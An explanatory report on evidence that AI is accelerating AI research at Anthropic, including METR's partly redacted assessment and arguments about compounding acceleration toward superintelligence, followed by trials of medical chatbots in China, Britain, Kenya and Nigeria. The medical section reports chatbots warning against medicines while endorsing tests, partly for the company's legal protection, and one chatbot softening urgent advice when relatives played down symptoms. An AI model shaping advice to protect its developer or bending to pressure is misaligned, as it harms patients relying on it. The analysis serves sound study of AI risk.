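METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a newer design that avoids the problem, because participants didn't choose their task and none had to work without AI. They all tried to make a program for training a language model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no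 AI. The task also has a clear numerical score, which most research does not.

Time saved on a task can also differ a lot from value gained. METR distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people already did, the speed-up on tasks they now choose to do, and the change in the value of their work. If an agent lets a programmer build a chart in one hour instead of sixteen, the speed-up is sixteenfold, but the chart may be worth very little if she would never have built it by hand. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate of the change in value was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR had doubts about even that estimate.

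### METR inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's company-wide study of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

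In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is a single index, the AECI, which is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI created. Any one benchmark, or standard test, is useful only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index combines many benchmarks by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The predicted score is then

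score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 1, a model with a capability of 2 should score 50%, one with 3 should score 73%, and one with 5 should score 95%. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once. This can place a new model and an old one on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few models have taken both the public and the internal tests, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

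METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in a single year. The interval accounts for chance under only one method of analysis. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The points on the index also have no natural unit, so a model that gains twice as many points in a year has not necessarily become twice as useful.

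When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations for the gap. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, part of the measured acceleration comes from an error in the starting point.

The earlier rate may also be a poor basis for comparison because METR's baseline period mixes a slower stretch with a faster one. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Scores for these models rose two to three times as fast as for other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, a little over halfway through the baseline period. The speedup also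 shows that a new training method can double the pace of progress without AI doing the research.

Critics had raised similar doubts about Anthropic's scores earlier in the year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of a jump in the index with the model Mythos Preview, suggested that Anthropic might optimise more for its own benchmarks. It also suggested that Mythos Preview might have used an unusual amount of computing power, in which case the jump could be temporary. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR had access to the computing figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That answers the second doubt fairly well, but outsiders can't check it.

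In late November METR discussed new figures from OpenAI on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The loss had been falling several times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The acceleration is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Anthropic or its choice of benchmarks. The figures don't show what caused the acceleration, since larger training runs also reduce the loss.

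### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for about 0.8 of that increase, and without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

The 80% figure is a judgment with substantial uncertainty. METR could rule out some other causes, above all computing power, and ask employees what had changed. It thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. The estimate is still informative, but it is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial of the same question would be.

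The public evidence on causes is mostly about code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. In a simple model where coding makes up a third of the work that goes into research and the rest stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. Kwa assumes that a line of AI-written code is as good and as concise as a line was before 2025, and some METR colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

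Evidence from other firms gives some reason to doubt that AI has sped up research. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, much as Jensen followed fishing regions that got phone coverage at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output did not rise by as much. With AI agents, people spent longer reviewing the code, left more comments and sent more of it back for revision. Anthropic's engineers may handle this better than most because they know the models well, but they also have to check what the models write.

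Staff surveys give even higher figures. AI Futures Project cites one from April 2026 in which Anthropic employees estimated their speed-up at about fourfold on average. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. METR's own 2025 trial is another reason for caution.

### What the redactions hide

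Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it disclosed both.

The reason is plausible, since a method that makes AI research faster would be valuable to a competitor. But outsiders can examine only the index and must trust METR for the rest. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are among the redacted material. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also redacted. He thinks METR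 is implying that the redacted case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Thais's standard requires that other researchers be able to reproduce a result, and by that standard the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration does not yet have public empirical support.

Even the index relies on models that outsiders cannot test. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue that the released models alone show a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace.

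Whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above a factor of two matters in practice because, under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI crosses a threshold the company calls dramatic acceleration. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a doubling overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

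METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought it already had. That threshold is 2, but the uncertainty in the estimate runs from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can tell whether it has been met.

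Press reports left out METR's qualification that its estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and an answer that someone can mark. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, opens by reporting that the company is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. Much of research consists of deciding what to try next or noticing that a result is odd, and the benchmarks in the index may not measure either. Even in programming, there is a large difference between passing a benchmark's tests and producing acceptable work. In March, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified.

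### Counting discoveries

If AI has sped up research, people outside AI companies should also be finding things faster. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, working for METR, gathered the public records they could find. They looked for changes in slope, where a series starts to rise faster after some date, and took January 2026 as the most likely date for AI's effect to appear.

They had good reasons to prefer slopes to lists of AI's achievements. A company that announces an AI discovery has usually chosen the best of many attempts, and outsiders find it hard to judge how important the result is. Lists can also overstate or understate AI's effect. If AI solves three problems that mathematicians would have solved that year anyway, its list grows by three but the total number solved stays the same. AI might also help many people without being credited. A change in the total rate includes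 all of these effects.

The clearest change was in the discovery of security flaws in software.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Of the 2026 flaws, marked as found with AI or by AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 27 |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

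OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the web, was on course for about eleven times as many reported flaws as in 2025. Cunningham and Rush could confirm that AI discovered 18 of its 27 marked flaws. Microsoft's figures show why it helps to look at how fast reports are increasing. Its reports were arriving at about two and a half times the 2025 rate, though only 1.3% of them mentioned AI. Either AI helped with many more than the records show, or something else also drove the rise.

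The number of reported flaws doesn't measure the outcome that matters to the public, which is whether criminals break in. VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 45% more reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers used. Defenders may have fixed the new flaws in time, or many of the flaws may have been minor. The attacks may also be yet to come, since they can happen months or years after a flaw becomes public.

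Mathematics had sped up somewhat by August, but the evidence was harder to interpret. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but that count measures writing as much as discovery. Cunningham and Rush therefore looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. AI had helped solve three of those problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. Cunningham and Rush called the evidence weak.

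Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in optimisation, where people compete to make a program faster or an answer better. The chess program Stockfish had kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, as it had since 2013. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, a fairly small share of the total. They found this puzzling because other researchers had shown in January that a simple AI method could beat the best known answer on every optimisation problem they tried.

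Part of the explanation may be that companies have good reason to keep cheaper training methods secret, so a public series can stay flat while private progress speeds up. Companies' announcements are hard to interpret. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one calculation by 23% and cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1%. Amdahl's law implies that the calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Fable 5 will help with building advanced language models, which may hold back outsiders in public contests.

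Spending distorts the series too. In April, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to people who look for and repair security flaws. If people pay for ten times as many searches at the same price per search, they will find more flaws even if AI is no better at finding them. Nobody has spent comparable sums on improving chess programs. The difference between a steep series and a flat one may therefore reflect differences in spending as much as differences in what AI can do.

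### Mathematics after August

One of the flat series was the matrix-multiplication exponent, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers, or matrices, grows with their size. This multiplication is the main calculation in training a neural network. With the method taught in schools, the exponent is 3, so doubling the size multiplies the work by eight. Mathematicians lowered the exponent from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, but their six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, to about 2.3713. In August, Cunningham and Rush saw no sign of acceleration and noted that people had found every proof in the series.

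In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. It lowered the exponent about fifty times as much as those six improvements combined. On 24 November the company released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

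The August list of Millennium Prize problems, which showed six of the seven as open, was out of date even sooner. Less than a month later, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, making heavy use of AI, proved the same result without any outside force. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was also settled that month.

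Cunningham and Rush were right about the data they had. But a flat series shows only that a change has not happened yet, and when the tools improve within months, it is little evidence against a change next quarter. They recalled that in April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel could still say that language models had not, as far as he knew, made "a single new discovery". Some forecasts instead predict too much change. Cunningham and Rush also quoted the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that AI would have solved about 99% of current mathematical questions by the end of 2026. That deadline is weeks away, though mathematicians would have to agree on what counts as a current question to judge the prediction.

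The proofs establish that AI can solve problems that defeated the best mathematicians for decades. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, so readers don't have to rely on the company's word or an expert's impression. The proofs are much weaker evidence that AI can do this efficiently. If 10,000 agents worked throughout the 88 hours, they did about a hundred years of continuous work in total. The proofs also don't show that AI is equally good where checking is slow, such as finding out whether a drug helps patients. Cunningham's distinction between models that share knowledge and models that create it depends on this kind of feedback from tests.

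The social effects of these results are a separate question, which researchers would have to answer by studying who uses them and for what. Engineers have designed aircraft with the Navier–Stokes equations for generations without knowing whether the solutions could blow up. Number theorists had already worked out much of what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Even the new exponent may change little in practice. Going from 2.3713 to 2.25 would cut the work for tables with 10,000 rows by a factor of three if everything else were equal, but it usually isn't. Programmers have never used the record-holding methods of recent decades, because the extra steps outweigh the savings except on impossibly large tables.

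### Whether the acceleration compounds

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, calls it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Her reason, given in her essay's subtitle, is that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. That would be faster than most outside forecasts, including those of the AI 2027 team.

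She begins by asking how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. Progress in AI comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. Suppose that each used to contribute half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the pace of better methods must triple for the total to double:

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2

If better methods used to contribute two thirds, their pace must rise 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

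Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two count equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each. With the same computing power, doubling the pace takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace. Allowing for that, she estimates a speed-up of about ten, meaning that each researcher would do ten days' work in a day. She adds that a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

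The answer depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If researchers' work had a weight of only one third, tripling the pace of discovery would take 27 times as much work from them. Cotra notes that a figure of ten is close to the speed-up of about twelve that Anthropic staff have informally reported. This agreement is weak evidence, because the programmers in METR's trial were so wrong about their own speed-up.

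A sceptic can also run Cotra's argument backwards. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April, considered it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff even four times as fast. With a fourfold speed-up, Cotra's assumptions give an overall pace of 1.5 to 1.7 times the old one, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is within METR's range of uncertainty. So either AI's help grew a great deal between April and October, or Anthropic has sped up less than the central estimate, or AI caused less of the speed-up. But recent sceptics have not forecast this well. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

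To see how a speedup could compound, suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models become good enough to double the pace of progress again each time the company makes as much progress as used to take two years. At today's doubled pace, the first step takes 12 months. The next takes six months and the one after that three, so any number of steps would fit into 24 months. Diminishing returns could prevent the doublings from coming faster and faster. If each doubling requires twice as much progress as the last, every step takes 12 months, and the pace doubles once a year. If each requires three times as much, the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

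The disagreement is therefore about how much each improvement helps research compared with how much harder the next one is to find. Forethought, a research group, examined two obstacles in 2025. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but thinks AI could find ways around them, since better methods have in the past reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic's redactions make this one of its hardest findings to assess.

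Another reason to expect a slowdown is that some recent gains may depend on growth in spending that can't last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributed part of the fast progress to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of all computing power, spending on it can't keep growing so much faster than the total. The analysis therefore predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. There was no sign of this at Anthropic up to October, but the prediction also covers 2027.

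The matrix-multiplication exponent provides some evidence for both sides. Returns to human effort had been shrinking for thirty years, and extrapolating from them would not have predicted AI's progress in the autumn. But AI then reached the limit, so no further research can lower the exponent. Methods for training AI may also reach a limit, as in AI 2027's example of falling training costs.

Anthropic's index could help settle the question during 2027. If the acceleration compounds, the index should soon rise at well over twice its old rate, perhaps four times. If diminishing returns are stronger, the index should keep rising at about twice the old rate or slow down, although a deliberate slowdown by the company would look much the same. Much of the evidence will come from unreleased models, and only Anthropic can decide whether to publish their scores.

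## Medical advice from chatbots in four trials

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but medical researchers can test AI's medical advice in randomised trials. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. The paper reports an experiment in China, and other teams published studies from Britain, Kenya and Nigeria in 2026. All four studies tested AI systems available by mid-2025.

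### A chatbot before the appointment

Chen and colleagues worked with a large public hospital in Sichuan Province, where patients book directly with specialists and a consultation lasts about nine minutes. For a month in June and early July 2025, the booking system randomly offered a chatbot to half of the patients who made online appointments with any of 117 doctors. Right after booking, on average about a day before the visit, these patients received a link to the chatbot and a message encouraging them to use it. The chatbot asked them to describe their symptoms, discussed what might be wrong and gave general medical information. The system did not offer the chatbot to patients of another 62 doctors, also chosen at random. Nobody told the doctors about the experiment.

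The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits. Patients offered the chatbot used it before 998 of their 5,828 visits (17%). Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it.

Eighty-seven percent of visits ended with a prescription, and 23% included a diagnostic test. Offering patients the chatbot changed both figures. Dividing each change by the share of those patients who used the chatbot gives its effect on the patients who used it.

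| Share of visits with | Effect of the offer (percentage points) | Effect of use (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| A prescription for traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| A prescription for antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Another visit within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

For prescriptions, the calculation is

4.6 ÷ 0.17 = 27

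As in the earlier blood-pressure example, this assumes that the offer has no effect on people who don't use it. That is plausible, but the hospital's message may have prompted some patients who never opened the chatbot to think over their symptoms or ask a different chatbot. If the message lowered prescriptions by one point among the 83% who ignored the link, the effect on users would be (4.6 − 0.83) ÷ 0.17, or about 22 points. Dividing by 0.17 also magnifies errors, so an error of one point in the effect of the offer becomes nearly six points in the effect of use. The result applies only to the kind of patient who opens such a link.

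Even 22 points would be a surprisingly large effect for conversations that averaged little more than one message and one reply. But the fall in prescriptions appears in the hospital's records, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on what patients remember or report.

Total spending did not change significantly. Patients who received the offer spent about 7 yuan less per visit on medicines and about 6 yuan more on tests, though the increase could easily be due to chance.

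### How caution carried over into treatment

Patients' treatment changed in the same direction as the chatbot's advice. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify 1,192 of the chatbot's replies. Of the replies that mentioned antibiotics, 88% contained a warning and 8% recommended them without reservation. For traditional Chinese medicine, the figures were 91% and 4%. But of the replies that mentioned diagnostic tests, 94.5% recommended them without reservation. The chatbot usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned other medicines in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 59% of its replies.

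Chen and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to legal risk. A company may face a lawsuit if its chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, but patients and the health system pay for unnecessary tests. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models included the aim of protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. To see whether other systems had the same imbalance, the researchers sent patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six recommended tests without reservation at least 92% of the time, but they did so for medicines only 10% to 56% of the time, depending on the model.

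The medical evidence is the same for every company, so this wide range suggests that design choices affect how cautious the advice is. Some of the range comes from how recommendations were counted, because GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" a drug, and this was included. The range also doesn't show that companies were mainly worried about lawsuits, because a company worried about people treating themselves without an examination would add the same warnings.

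The advice seems to have reached doctors through their patients. In a survey after the visit, 81% of chatbot users said they had told the doctor about it. Prescriptions fell and tests rose mainly among doctors who had said they were open to what patients learn elsewhere, while doctors who stressed their own authority changed much less. Doctors treated patients who did not have the chatbot as before, and the effect disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. Some doctors may have ordered extra tests to protect themselves from better-informed patients, but that would not easily explain why tests rose mainly among the most receptive doctors.

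However, the experiment randomised access to one chatbot, not how cautious its advice was. Patients might have asked for fewer medicines after any conversation that made them think about their illness. A trial could settle this by giving some patients a cautious chatbot and others one that recommends medicines more freely. If the cautious advice was the reason, how a few companies word their chatbots' advice could affect how often millions of people take antibiotics.

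It is hard to say whether patients benefited. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe drugs, including antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been needed. The only result resembling a health outcome is the fall in repeat visits, which was barely statistically significant, and not significant once the researchers accounted for similarities among patients of the same doctor. Patients may also return less often for reasons other than better health.

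The survey suggests that the offer harmed the relationship between patients and doctors. Among patients with the offer, 83% were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86% of other patients, and 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90%. The difference in satisfaction could be due to chance, but the difference in intended compliance was statistically significant. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with the offer were somewhat less likely to answer, so the groups may not be comparable. Hospital records show that patients with the offer bought their medicines and completed their tests about as often as the others.

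### Good answers that people did not use

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots helped people understand what was wrong with them, which the Chinese experiment did not. The study involved 1,298 adults in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient, listed the conditions they might have, and chose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

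Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, all released in 2024, or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which mostly meant web search or their own knowledge.

When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, the models named one only 66% to 73% of the time. Participants included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. They chose the right course of action at most 44% of the time, about as often as the control group.

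People did worse at naming relevant conditions with chatbots than with the sources they already had. The control group, which used those sources, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important symptoms. In only seven of those 16 did the participant mention more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

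Information was also lost between the models' replies and participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. In participants' final lists, 39% of the conditions were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

A doctor would have asked for the missing symptoms, a step that a model skips if it relies on users to volunteer the right facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes an older study in which doctors read the referral letters of 80 new outpatients and asked about their symptoms and history. The diagnosis they made at this stage matched the final one for 66 patients.

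The participants in the British study weren't ill, which is an important limitation. They described symptoms they had read about, while real patients can feel where it hurts and have more reason to keep asking questions. But real patients may also be frightened or confused, so the study could have either underestimated or overestimated how well they would do.

### Newer chatbots, with and without people

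Later studies have tested newer models on similar problems, though often without human users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. In more than half of clear emergencies, it recommended a medical assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. Its advice in borderline cases became less urgent when the test messages mentioned friends or relatives who played down the symptoms.

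*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes such failures partly to how researchers ask the questions. It reports that several newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were 6.4 percentage points more accurate when the messages resembled a patient's own words than when they resembled an exam. But AI models had drafted the cases under a doctor's direction, and when Bean and his co-authors replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulated users did better than the real people. Good results with artificial patients are therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

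*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with people preparing for real appointments. The researchers, all at Google, randomly assigned users of the company's health app to a plain chatbot or to one that ran on the same model but had instructions to gather background information, explain what to expect and help choose questions for the doctor. Of the users who answered a survey, 74% felt well prepared after using the chatbot with instructions, compared with 57% after using the plain one.

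This is encouraging, because the structured chatbot asked for the kind of information that British participants had left out. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and its analysis includes only 802 of the 5,960 people who entered. It also doesn't show whether anyone got a better diagnosis. Doctors who reviewed the conversations preferred the structured version too, but their ratings of individual conversations didn't correlate significantly with the patients' ratings.

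### Better decisions in Kenya

Clinicians may be better placed than patients to use medical advice, since they know which symptoms matter and can examine the patient. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult to help clinicians. The tool reads what a clinician enters in the electronic record and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it has found no problem, and red means the clinician should reconsider.

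*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool over 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed the records afterwards found that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment than those without it. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* names OpenAI as a funder, and some of the researchers worked for Penda. Those ties are a reason to want an independent test, but the larger problem is that finding fewer errors in the records does not show that more patients recovered.

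Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, therefore ran a trial that followed patients after they went home. The trial covered 16 Penda clinics and 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of these officers to use the AI tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it. They randomised clinicians rather than individual patients, a design called a cluster-randomised trial, because a clinician who used the tool with some patients could not realistically be expected to forget its advice when treating others.

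Research assistants who did not know which patients' clinicians had used AI phoned the patients three and 14 days later. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed a higher level of care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Family doctors, who also did not know which clinicians had used AI, decided which reported events counted as failures.

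Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), a difference that was not significant. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with AI, at 0.77 times the odds without it, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The uneven spread of the two groups over the clinics could explain the change of direction. At one clinic 329 patients had a clinician with AI and 24 had one without, while at another the figures were 90 and 585. In an invented example, AI reduces failures by a fifth everywhere, from 1% to 0.8% at an easy clinic and from 4% to 3.2% at a difficult one. If the easy clinic treats 3,000 patients without AI and 1,000 with it, and the difficult clinic does the reverse, the overall failure rate is 1.75% without AI and 2.6% with it, so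 AI appears harmful even though it reduced failures at both clinics.

Clinicians' decisions improved more clearly. When expert doctors reviewed 2,000 consultations, clinicians with AI had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for their treatment plan. If 60% of diagnoses would have been good enough without AI, odds 1.74 times as high would raise that to about 72%.

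### What the Kenyan trial could detect

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. A standard formula shows why they could not promise much more. If the failure rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂,

patients per group = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 7.84 comes from the 80% chance and the usual 5% threshold for significance. A fall from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300 patients per group. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional one provides less information. To allow for this, the researchers multiplied 2,300 by 1.5, which gives about 3,500 per group. They aimed for 9,000 patients in total, which left room for dropouts.

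If AI reduces failures by only a fifth, from 2% to 1.6%, a trial would need about 26,000 patients per group by the same calculation, or 52,000 in all. Hospital admissions and deaths are even harder to study because the main analysis included only 31 of them. Two outside researchers estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in these events, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

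The trial could therefore have shown a large claim to be wrong, and it largely did. If AI Consult halved treatment failures, the odds ratio would be about 0.5, which is just outside the main confidence interval, though a different method of analysis puts the lower end of the interval almost exactly at 0.5. The trial does not rule out a reduction of a fifth.

A small effect could also be worth having. If 20 of every 1,000 patients had a treatment failure, clinicians' mistakes caused half of these failures, and AI advice prevented a third of the ones caused by mistakes, there would be about three fewer failures per 1,000 patients. In the trial, using GPT-4o cost four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000, so preventing a failure would cost about $12 in model fees. But a trial would need roughly 76,000 patients to detect the difference reliably.

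The tool may also have saved money. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI. That saving was larger than the model's fees, but the comparison doesn't include the cost of building and maintaining the system. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial, and they found no significant change in correct antibiotic use among patients with a fever.

They found no sign that the tool had caused serious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms or detect rare benefits.

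### Two sets of doctors in Nigeria

Doctors who judge a record afterwards can only use what someone wrote down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) checked their judgment against that of doctors who had examined the patients. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients between January and May 2025. For each patient, a health worker wrote a plan, received comments on it from a language model and could then revise it. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The doctor later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

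Comparing two plans for the same patient removes differences between patients, so the study needed far fewer people than the Kenyan trial. But no patient received treatment based on the AI's advice, so the study can't show whether that advice would have made anyone healthier.

In response to the advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their choice of tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care.

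The doctors who had examined the patients saw little improvement. Three academic doctors also reviewed the written notes for 59 patients, and their view was much more favourable.

| Who rated the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before AI advice | Change after AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, from the notes | 59 | 63% | −15.8 points |
| Clinic doctors, same patients | 59 | 93% | −3.6 points (not significant) |
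| Clinic doctors, all patients they rated | 450 | 64% | −0.9 points (not significant) |

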